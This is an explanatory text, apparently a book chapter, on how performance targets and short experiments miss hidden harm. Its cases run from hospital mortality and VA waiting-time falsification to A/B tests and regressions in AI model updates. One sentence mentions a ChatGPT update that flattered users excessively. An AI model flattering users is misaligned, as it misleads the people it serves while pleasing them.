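The strongest statistical warning was the hospital standardized mortality ratio, or HSMR:

HSMR = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths.

The expected number is how many of the hospital's patients would have died at the national average death rate for patients of the same age, diagnosis and so on. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a company that publishes hospital statistics, reported a ratio of 127 for the trust in 2005/06. Alerts about particular conditions and operations followed, some from CUSUM charts. *Data blindness*, from the health-service computing news site Digital Health, reports seven of these alerts between July 2007 and March 2008. Four more came after the Healthcare Commission began its investigation, and the commission called the total of 11 unprecedented.

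When the regulator announced its investigation, Digital Health reported that the trust blamed its high mortality ratio on an inadequate system for recording and coding. Hospitals assign a code to each diagnosis, and missing codes make patients look healthier than they are. The estimate of expected deaths is then too low, which makes the ratio of actual to expected deaths too high.

This explanation had some support. The Healthcare Commission confirmed that the trust's coding had been poor, and its head of investigations said at the time that a high death rate does not necessarily mean that care is unsafe. Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013) recounts that a rival statistics company, CHKS, found that the trust was not unusual on CHKS's own measure. But to raise a true ratio of 100 to 127, poor coding would have had to leave out about 21% of the expected deaths.

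The trust could have tested the explanation by reading the notes of patients who had died. If coding was to blame, the notes should have shown sicker patients and decent care. The trust did review samples of notes, but the Healthcare Commission found that the reviews weren't objective or rigorous enough and had missed evidence of poor care. The Commission's own team read the notes of 30 patients who had died, and many showed at least one failure in treatment or monitoring. The high death rate was also confined to emergency patients. Bad coding might have affected their figures more than those of patients having planned operations, but an understaffed emergency department would also have affected emergency patients more.

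| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | A regulator reports that the trust lacks effective oversight of clinical care |
| April 2003 | Death rates for emergency patients are higher than expected from this point on |
| 2006/07 | The trust cuts more than 150 posts |
| April 2007 | Dr Foster publishes the ratio of 127, and the trust starts to monitor clinical outcomes |
| July 2007 | The first of the later alerts arrives |
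| February 2008 | The trust gains foundation status |
| March 2008 | The Healthcare Commission begins its investigation |
| March 2009 | The Healthcare Commission publishes its findings |

Nearly five years passed between the first year of high death rates in these data and the investigation, including 11 months after the high ratio became public. The delay in detection may have been longer, because the ratio was already high at the start of the series. The data therefore can't show when care began to deteriorate, or whether it had ever been good.

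### Why nobody knows how many patients died of poor care

Newspapers widely reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients died unnecessarily at Mid Staffordshire. *Rigging the death rate*, in the London Review of Books, finds it unclear how some newspapers arrived at 1,200. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* quotes Francis's warning that it would be unsafe to infer any number or range of avoidable deaths from the mortality figures.

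The Healthcare Commission calculated that chance was an unlikely explanation for the high death rates, but this doesn't identify the cause. Suppose 127 patients die and the expected number is 100, which makes 27 "excess" deaths. If better coding raises the expected number to 115, the excess falls to 12, although the same patients have died after the same care. The excess also isn't a count of avoidable deaths. A hospital with no excess deaths can still have patients who die of neglect, if enough of its other patients do better than expected.

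Researchers also dispute whether the ratio is good at finding bad hospitals. Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013) point out in *The findings of the Mid-Staffordshire Inquiry* that hospitals with high ratios are investigated and those with low ratios aren't. Finding terrible care at one hospital with a high ratio therefore can't show how many such hospitals provide acceptable care, or how many hospitals with ordinary ratios provide poor care. The alerts at Mid Staffordshire were a good reason to examine the care there, but the investigation's conclusions rest on what the investigators then saw and heard and don't depend on a death toll.

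### False waiting times at US veterans' hospitals

At Mid Staffordshire, the four-hour target mostly harmed care that the target didn't measure. At hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), staff falsified the measured waiting times. The VA aimed to schedule appointments within 14 days and included this goal in employees' performance contracts. The director of the Phoenix VA hospital system made access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal" and claimed large improvements in 2013.

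The VA measured a wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen. Suppose a veteran called on 1 March and asked for the earliest appointment, which was on 1 May. The true wait was 61 days, but if the scheduler entered 1 May as the date the veteran wanted, the computer recorded a wait of zero.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reported that 30 of 79 employees involved in scheduling in Phoenix said they had entered a wrong date that produced a false wait of zero. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits longer than 14 days or been told to do so. Staff also left veterans off the official electronic waiting list for primary care. The list had about 1,400 names, but investigators found more than 3,500 other veterans waiting elsewhere, some on printouts in schedulers' desks. The investigators needed time to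 find them. Their interim report three months earlier had counted only about 1,700 unlisted veterans, according to The Washington Times (2014).

A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for care. The Inspector General's team identified 40 people who died while on the electronic waiting list between April 2013 and April 2014. Of 3,409 patients whose records the team examined, 28 had suffered a clinically significant delay, and six of those had died. The team could not conclusively attribute any death to the lack of timely care.

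VA officials had known about the practices for years. A senior official sent a memorandum about inappropriate scheduling in April 2010, and the regional director reported violations in Phoenix in January 2012 and again in May 2013. That same month, headquarters waived the requirement that hospital directors certify each year that they were following the scheduling rules. The practices drew wide publicity in 2014, when Congress and the national media took up the story. Dr Samuel Foote, who had retired from the Phoenix hospital, was one of the main complainants. VA Secretary Eric Shinseki resigned two days after the interim report, as HMP Global Learning Network recounts, and his acting successor removed the 14-day goal from employees' contracts.

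In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, falsification can also be treated as an activity on which a worker can spend effort, and it is attractive when it takes less effort than real improvement. In Phoenix, changing a date took seconds, while shortening the queue would have required more doctors. Broadening the objective would not have helped an overseer who was relying on false data. The Inspector General's team got closer to the true waits by sampling completed appointments and looking for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care.

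### Evidence that the four-hour target helped

Scandals become public because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to what targets usually do. Some results from broader studies of the English health targets are surprisingly favourable.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines what it calls "targets and terror", the system under which the government rated every English hospital and threatened to replace the managers of the worst. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. Patients surely benefited from some of this, but Bevan and Hood also collected examples of gaming. Some ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of response times just inside their eight-minute target. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling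 and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost vision as a result. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the national improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) used data from English hospitals to test whether hospitals had taken effort away from other work to meet the four-hour target, or had gamed the figure. Waiting times had fallen a great deal, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects critics had proposed.

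Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) went further in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* and estimated the effect on deaths. Their method uses a peculiarity in the waiting times:

1. Far more patients leave the emergency department just before four hours than just after. Without a target, the number leaving should change smoothly from one minute to the next.
2. A smooth curve, fitted to waits too far from the limit for the target to affect them, estimates how long patients would otherwise have stayed.
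3. The difference between this curve and the actual waits gives the time the target saved.
4. A similar comparison of death rates gives the effect on survival.

The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14%. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to hospital. Gruber and his colleagues compared patients with different conditions, and departments at busy and quiet times, and concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, probably saved lives. The estimate assumes that the smooth curve correctly shows what would have happened without the target, which nobody can observe. Deaths fell here even though the spike just before four hours would look to many people like plain evidence of gaming.

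These results are compatible with what happened in Stafford, because an average across England can improve while one understaffed hospital gets worse, and survival can improve while dignity declines. Hospital records include deaths but not patients' untouched lunches. Kelman and Friedman could test only for side effects that somebody had proposed and that the data could reveal. Their study and that of Gruber, Hoe and Stoye make it unlikely that the target caused a large, general loss of life, but they are much weaker evidence about the kind of care Stafford's patients complained about.

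### When both kinds of quality rise

The value of *k* can vary within the same kind of service. Two randomized trials paid primary school teachers for better test scores and found different effects on what the bonus did not cover. In rural India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found that pupils improved in mathematics and language, which earned bonuses, and also in science and social studies, which did not. In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) found higher scores on the exams that counted towards the bonus but not on other exams. Kenyan teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework.

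The test may be part of the explanation. The Indian test included conceptual as well as mechanical questions, so drilling was probably less useful than teaching. A similar difference may explain some of the hospital results. Seeing a heart-attack patient sooner is good care and helps meet the four-hour target, whereas moving the patient to an unstaffed room only helps meet the target.

Resources probably matter as well. English health spending grew quickly in the early 2000s, and a hospital that can hire another doctor doesn't have to take one away from a sicker patient. A department that has been wasting its patients' time can also become faster by organizing itself better, without harming care. Revenue and engagement in the recommendation example could likewise rise at first with almost no loss elsewhere. Once a department has used up these options, it can get faster only by giving up something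 else. Mid Staffordshire already had too few nurses when it tightened its finances and pursued the four-hour target, so it had little to give up except care.

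## Losses to customers that short experiments do not show

Private firms can also improve their figures at their customers' expense, but large online firms can check for this with *A/B tests*, which hospitals mostly lack. In an A/B test, a firm randomly assigns some users to the current version of a product and others to a changed version, then compares how they behave. Both groups experience the same season, news and competition, so the group using the current version serves as a baseline, and nobody has to remember what the product used to be like.

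Firms need these tests because their staff are bad at predicting what will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the figure they were meant to improve. The tests are usually short. A 2013 example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is a two-week test with 10% of users on each version.

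A two-week experiment is long enough to show whether people click on a new button, but it may be too short to show harm that emerges as customers gradually change their habits, lose trust or leave. Someone who always opens a music app on the way to work may keep doing so for months after it has become annoying. People may click on several bad advertisements before they stop trusting them, and a dissatisfied customer may stay until a better alternative comes along. These losses come after the firm has already benefited from the change.

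### Worse search results, more searches

In one Bing experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements were more relevant than the ordinary results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by those measures the bug looked like a great success.

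Kohavi and colleagues show what went wrong by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

In a search experiment, sessions per user is the revealing figure, because satisfied people come back more often. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Queries per session are ambiguous, since people may search more because they are struggling or less because they have given up. An experiment can't measure the effect on users per month, because the experimenters decide how many users each group gets.

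If the bug had raised queries per session by 15% and reduced sessions per user by 4%, queries per user would have risen by about 10% even though people were already coming back less. These numbers are invented because Kohavi and colleagues don't report how sessions per user changed in this experiment. They do recommend sessions per user as a key part of the standard Bing uses to judge its experiments.

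Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. Running an experiment longer makes many estimates more precise because more users take part. But the differences in sessions between light and heavy users also grow over time, which cancels most of the gain for this metric. To halve the margin of error, Bing would need about four times as many users each day. A firm can therefore have a precise estimate of the extra revenue but only a vague one of the harm.

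Another safeguard is to distrust results that look too good. Kohavi's later textbook, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes an alert that goes off when revenue in a Bing experiment is suspiciously high. The alert usually indicates a serious bug, but in one case a new ad layout really had raised revenue by 12% without significantly harming the main measures of user experience.

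*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the effect of a change can fade as curiosity wears off or grow as people get used to it. But Kohavi and colleagues couldn't find an experiment in which such learning turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most apparent trends in the first few days were due to chance. When a significant harm changed over time, it grew more often than it shrank. This suggests that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right but may get its size wrong, although the tests could not have detected a reversal that took longer than they ran.

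Users can also take a long time to recover from a bad experience. In one experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had still not fully recovered three months later.

### How Google measured learning to ignore ads

People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones may become more willing to click. Researchers at Google call these effects *ads blindness* and *ads sightedness*. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured both.

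Simply running an A/B test for longer did not work. Showing more ads has a large immediate effect on clicks, and this effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. The variation can be larger than the effect of learning. The researchers therefore added periods in which both groups saw the same ads:

1. Both groups start with the current ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets the changed ads, typically for about three months, while the other keeps the current ones.
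3. Both groups get the same ads again. Any difference in how often they click must now come from what they experienced in step 2.

But this method gives an answer only at the end. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the changed ads to a fresh random group every day, drawn from a large pool of users who almost always saw the current ads. Each day's group saw the same kind of ads as the long-exposed group but lacked its months of experience with them.

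Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve. An invented example shows how this can mislead a short test. Suppose extra ads immediately raise total clicks by 4%, while learning eventually makes users 6% less willing to click. If the remaining learning shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 60 days, then:

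| Day | Fall in willingness to click | Net change in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +4.0% |
| 14 | 1.2% | +2.7% |
| 61 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 90 | 4.7% | −0.8% |
| Eventually | 6.0% | −2.2% |

An ordinary two-week test would support adding the ads. With Google's method, the firm can also see the middle column, so it knows that the gain is disappearing and can estimate where the gain will end up.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. This let them predict long-run effects from measurements available in a short test. In 2011 Google changed the auction that selects and orders ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited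 both users and the business, but they worked for Google, and their summary gives no revenue figures that outsiders could check.

A good method did not determine how many ads Google later showed. According to The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020), Google decided in 2015 to test a fourth ad at the top of search results, although some employees objected that it could reduce quality. One unnamed source attributed the decision to pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations.

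But more advertising doesn't always harm users. Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million US users. Judging by their behaviour, users preferred the version with more prominent ads. An overseer who assumed that every extra ad harms users would have raised a false alarm.

### Pandora's 21 months of advertising

The music service Pandora ran its experiment long enough to see where the effect of ads stopped growing. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) first described the experiment, and Goli, Huang and colleagues revised the analysis in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, to three, four or six interruptions per hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each interruption. Another 10% formed a control group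 that heard the usual number of ads. Almost 35 million people took part.

Listeners heard fewer ads than planned, partly because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for a slot. The groups still differed substantially:

| Group | Ads heard per hour | Listening hours in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 |

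The gap in listening opened gradually and stabilized only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end. In a one-month test, an extra ad per hour would therefore have seemed to reduce listening by about 0.6%, but the long-run loss was about 2%. They conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

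Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or not at all. Only about 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. An overseer who tracked only listening time on those days would have missed most of the decline, just as an overseer at Bing who counted only queries would have missed the harm.

Extra ads also persuaded some people to pay for the version without ads. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points and the share of people who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for every one who subscribed. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment on more than seven million users, in which the effect on subscriptions stabilized in under six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A firm that ended the experiment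 after six months would have seen the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

Even this experiment probably underestimates the harm somewhat, because Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. People who used only the website experienced no difference. The experiment had about 1.8 million people in each small group, so the margin of error in comparing the group with the most ads to the control group was about half a percentage point. A service with a hundredth as many listeners would have a margin of about five points, so it would probably miss the 2.9% loss even after 21 months.

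When Goli and colleagues ignored the experiment's random assignment and compared the same listeners over time, as one would with ordinary usage data, they overestimated the effect of ads on listening hours about threefold. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours run out of eligible ads, which makes it look as if hearing fewer ads caused them to listen more.

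Knowing the true loss would not necessarily have led Pandora to play fewer ads. The group with the most ads heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the fewest and listened about 4.5% less, so it heard roughly 75% more ads in total. If advertisers paid close to the usual price for the extra ads, Pandora could earn more while its listeners were worse off. The researchers' agreement with Pandora didn't allow them to discuss whether this happened.

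### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Google and Pandora already recorded the clicks and listening hours that revealed the losses, but in many workplaces nobody records quality at all. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) used this lack of records to test whether workers sacrifice unmeasured quality to produce more, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when effort spent on one leaves less for the other.

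The experiment involved 126 workers in five factories in Fujian province who did simple tasks such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products, and didn't record who had made a faulty one. After a baseline period, every worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid extra for each unit above an hourly target. On the other day, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Inspectors secretly checked everything the workers made.

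The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the letter alone. The average defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that a worker made, was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the letter and bonus rates could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

Hong and colleagues also report a much larger rise in defects, 72%, from a statistical model that compares each worker with themselves. The model uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every defect rate. As a result, going from no defects to 1% counts about 17 times as much as going from 1% to 2%, and the estimate depends heavily on how many hours had no defects. The researchers say their results hold with other choices of the added number and without logarithms, so the direction of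 the change is more convincing than its exact size.

The trade-off appeared only among workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defects clearly increased. Workers who were already paid per unit (a *piece rate*) produced only about 4% more, with no significant change in defects, perhaps because they were already working close to their limit. A firm that already pays for quantity may therefore see little further harm from a new bonus, even if paying for quantity had reduced quality there earlier.

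The bonus increased output even after subtracting defective alarms. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much a faulty alarm harms the person who buys it, which the factory's output figures don't measure. Each bonus period lasted only about a day, so the experiment can't show whether quality would have fallen further over months.

The factories would have had trouble detecting this loss through their own inspections. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, distinguishing defect rates of 1.2% and 1.6% requires checking about 13,500 possible mistakes under each condition. If inspectors checked 5% of possible mistakes, they would reach that number only after workers had made products with 270,000 possible mistakes under each condition.

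Better inspection might prevent some of the harm as well as reveal it. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, in which managers could observe the quality of the work. Workers offered a bonus for quantity did not sacrifice quality, although they earned nothing extra for maintaining it.

### What a holdout can and cannot reveal

Pandora's experiment tested one kind of change, but large online firms constantly make new changes. A *holdout* is a group that a firm keeps on the old version to measure the long-run effects of a change. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day and use a holdout to measure the combined effect of many changes. He found that Facebook's holdout could serve as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

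Holdouts are particularly useful against drift. Suppose a firm makes 100 changes, each of which reduces use of its product by 0.1%. A test of any one change would need a very large number of users to detect the loss, but together the changes reduce use by about 9.5%. The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a holdout that measures all 100 changes together needs only about one nine-thousandth as many users as a test of a single change. But the firm can't learn from the holdout which changes were responsible.

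A holdout also can't reveal harm that reaches everyone. If a search engine's new ranking rewards sensational articles, publishers may write more of them, and people in the holdout will find the same articles on the web. Use may fall by 5% both in the holdout and among other users, leaving no difference between the groups. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on users don't capture effects on advertisers and publishers, or how they respond.

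Readers can affect each other too, for example by sharing fewer links to a site that annoys them. To allow for this, Gwern, a writer who tested advertising on his own website, switched ads on and off for the whole site in two-day blocks and measured total traffic. But if resentment builds up over months, it will also affect traffic on the days without ads. Comparing whole cities or countries could avoid this problem if people in different places rarely influence each other, but a firm has far fewer places than users to compare.

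Some losses do not change people's behavior. A person may use a social network just as often while becoming lonelier, or keep relying on a search engine after it becomes less accurate, because its errors are hard to spot. People may even prefer the worse version, as some users did in A/B tests of a ChatGPT update that flattered them too much. To find such losses, a firm has to examine the quality directly, for example by surveying both test groups or checking the accuracy of the answers they get.

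Finally, a loss can develop more slowly than the holdout lasts. If a loss follows the same kind of curve as in the Google example, but with a time constant of five years instead of 60 days, a three-month study will show only about 5% of the final loss, and one as long as Pandora's will show only about 30%. A holdout also doesn't show any decline that happened before it began.

Keeping a holdout for years creates its own problems. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes the problem of unstable *cookies*, the small files by which websites recognize a browser. If 10% of users delete theirs every month, only 28% of the original group is still identifiable after a year. Another problem is survivorship bias. If the most dissatisfied customers leave and the firm surveys only those who remain, the changed version may appear to have happier customers. Pandora avoided much of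 this by assigning people by user account and counting those who had left as listening for zero hours.

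## Individual failures hidden by average gains in model updates

A holdout compares averages, so a loss to some users may not show up if others gain as much. AI developers have the same problem when they replace a model. They usually judge the new version by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and that score can rise even if the new version fails at things the old one did well. Software engineers call such a failure a *regression*. A *negative flip* is a regression on a single test item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong.

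### Counting what an update loses

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test items. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The negative flip rate is 4%, and a quarter of the new model's errors (40 of 160) are on cases the old model got right.

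The average can't reveal this because it depends only on the difference between gains and losses:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

where a positive flip is an item that goes from wrong to right. A rise from 80% to 84% could come from 40 gains and no losses, or from 200 gains and 160 losses. Someone who knows only the two averages therefore knows only that the negative flip rate is somewhere between 0 and 16%. To find out where, a developer has to keep the old model's answers and compare them with the new ones item by item. This requires no extra tests.

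### Why retraining alone produces flips

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, unmeasured attributes decline because they compete with measured ones for resources. Flips can happen without this competition. Neural network training starts from random settings and can produce many different networks that have nearly the same average error but make mistakes on different items.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting point. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2%.

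Better models also make new mistakes. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small classifier, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 25.9%. But 4.9% of the images were negative flips, meaning that the old model got them right and the new one got them wrong, so about 19% of the remaining errors were new. Flips were more common when an update doubled the number of categories from 500 to 1,000, affecting 8% of the images from the original categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also says that flips are most likely when an update adds categories, which makes sense because there are more possible wrong answers.

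Comparing a flip rate with the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent helps show whether it is high. In the first example, independent errors would make the new model fail on 16% of the 80% that the old one got right, for a negative flip rate of 12.8%. The actual rate of 4% is 31% of that. Yan and colleagues found a ratio of 30% for two ResNet-18 models trained separately on the same images.

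### Flips in language models

Researchers soon applied the measure to language. Cai and colleagues (2022) adapted it to structured tasks, in which the answer is a graph instead of a single label. In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tested updates of general language models. They trained the old and new versions on the same task and compared their answers on tests including HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

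| Update and test | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Share of the old model's right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, GSM8K | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

Flips were generally more common where the overall gain was small. But the negative flip rate can mislead when the old model is weak, as the last row shows. Phi 1 solved so few problems that the rate had to be low, even though its successor failed on more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

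Echterhoff and colleagues also report negative flip rates above 60%, which seem to come from summarizing conversations. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary and counted any drop in score as a negative flip. Two equally good models would each score lower than the other about half the time, so a rate near 50% may reflect only differences in wording.

Flips persist in newer models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested real updates of openly available models with seven to nine billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 but missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right. Given the net gain, it must have got about 428 questions right that Qwen2.5 had got wrong. On GSM8K,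 a maths test, it missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right. One reason may be that the models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MMLU-Pro questions immediately. The rates may be different for the models most people use, because the tested models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026 and Sheng and Lu turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after *post-training* to find the stage of development at which models lose answers. Post-training teaches a model that has already learned from large amounts of text to follow instructions or reason. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they found less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. Instruction training brought low to moderate losses overall,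 with larger losses in questions about culture and general knowledge, and gains in maths. Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, but an average would let such gains offset losses.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in format. Models trained for programming sometimes put their answers inside code, which made them hard for the grading software to extract. A user reading the reply might still find the answer.

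### Compressed models with the same accuracy

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. The most common method, *quantization*, stores the model's numbers with less precision. The compressed model is supposed to replace the original without users noticing, and developers usually check this by comparing the two models' accuracy.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, but under every scheme except the most precise, many answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Larger models changed fewer answers, but even a 70-billion-parameter model changed 3–8% of its answers under four-bit quantization.

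Random disturbances correct about as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the probabilities a model gives to its first and second choices, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If compression changes 5% of the right answers, it spoils 30. If it also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers and half of the new answers are right, it corrects 30, and accuracy is still 60%.

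These changes can matter outside multiple-choice tests. In longer conversations graded by GPT-4, Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests whether a disagreement between a model and its compressed copy on a question is a sign that the answer is wrong.

### Users who have learned when to trust a model

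If all mistakes are equally bad and nobody relies on particular answers, an update that corrects 80 wrong answers but introduces 40 new errors is an improvement. A developer who rejected every update that introduced new errors would almost never release one.

But people who use a model regularly learn where it fails. Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied these "mental models" in teams of people and AI. Echterhoff and colleagues cite this work when they warn that an update can interfere with a user's sense of what a model can do.

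The first example shows how a more accurate model can make its user less accurate. Suppose a lawyer has learned which 200 of the 1,000 questions the old model gets wrong. She answers those herself, always correctly, and accepts the other 800 answers without checking. Together they get everything right. After the update, she still answers the same 200 questions herself, although the model would now get 80 of them right. She also still accepts the other 800 answers without checking, and 40 of them are now wrong. The model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, but their combined accuracy has fallen from 100% to 96%.

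She could learn the new pattern, but she no longer checks the answers that have become unreliable. She may find out only when one of the mistakes causes trouble. A real user would know the model much less exactly, so the old team would start below 100% and the fall would probably be smaller.

Even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause problems. Echterhoff and colleagues note that users may have developed ways of coping with a model's usual mistakes. Other software may also depend on those mistakes, which Yan and colleagues give as one reason companies update their models so rarely.

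### Telling noise from loss

Some flips are only luck, because a model that can't answer a four-option question can still guess correctly, and its successor may guess differently. Guessing could explain every flip in the first example. Suppose the new model can answer every question the old one could answer without guessing, and each model guesses on the rest. The new model is wrong on 160 questions. The old model could only guess on these too, but it would have guessed a quarter of them, or 40, correctly. The test would then show 40 negative flips even though the new model had lost no knowledge.

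Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing by subtracting the expected number of chance flips. For a test with *k* options, their estimate is

chance flip rate = old error rate / (*k* − 1) × new error rate.

In the example, this is 0.20 / 3 × 0.16, or about 11 flips in 1,000 questions, which leaves 29 that look like forgetting. The formula assumes that the new model fails on the old model's lucky guesses no more often than on other questions. If it also has to guess on those questions, it fails on three quarters of them, and the correction removes too few flips.

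Asking each model the same question several times gives better evidence than asking it once. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked old and new versions of Llama and Qwen 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, then applied a method from clinical psychology that counts a change as reliable if it is at least about twice its standard error. By this standard, 425 questions reliably changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. A separate comparison with one answer per question missed 179 of them. It flagged 329 questions as changed, including 83 that had not reliably changed.

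That standard is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty, because it uses the same standard error for all questions. For Llama, a shift of two answers out of ten was enough. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, luck produces shifts of different sizes this often:

| Difference in right answers out of ten | Chance if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 50% |
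| 5 or more | 4% |
| 9 or more | 0.004% |

Many of the smaller changes may therefore be noise. But half of the questions that changed reliably between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 shifted by at least nine answers out of ten, which luck can't explain. Of the 2,000 questions, 306 improved and 254 got worse, while average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Cacioli reports that shuffling the labels "old" and "new" could have produced as many as 254 losses. Shuffling seems to leave the size of each shift unchanged, so it tests whether losses are unusually common compared with gains, not whether they are noise.

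The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 lost more questions than it gained in physics, as did Qwen3 in law, although both models improved on average. An overseer can find losses like these by breaking the average down by subject, without examining individual questions.

### Remedies and what they cost

A developer could avoid all negative flips by keeping the old model. The remedies are meant to avoid most of them while keeping the new model's improvement.

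One is *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Yan and colleagues trained the new classifier to imitate the old one, with six times as much weight on images the old one had got right. They also tried *ensembles*, which average the outputs of several separately trained models, in this case 16. The quirks of individual models partly cancel out, so an old and a new ensemble make more similar mistakes. For the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the results per 1,000 images were:

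| Method | All mistakes | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 259 | 49 |
| Distillation | 265 | 29 |
| Ensembles | 222 | 16 |

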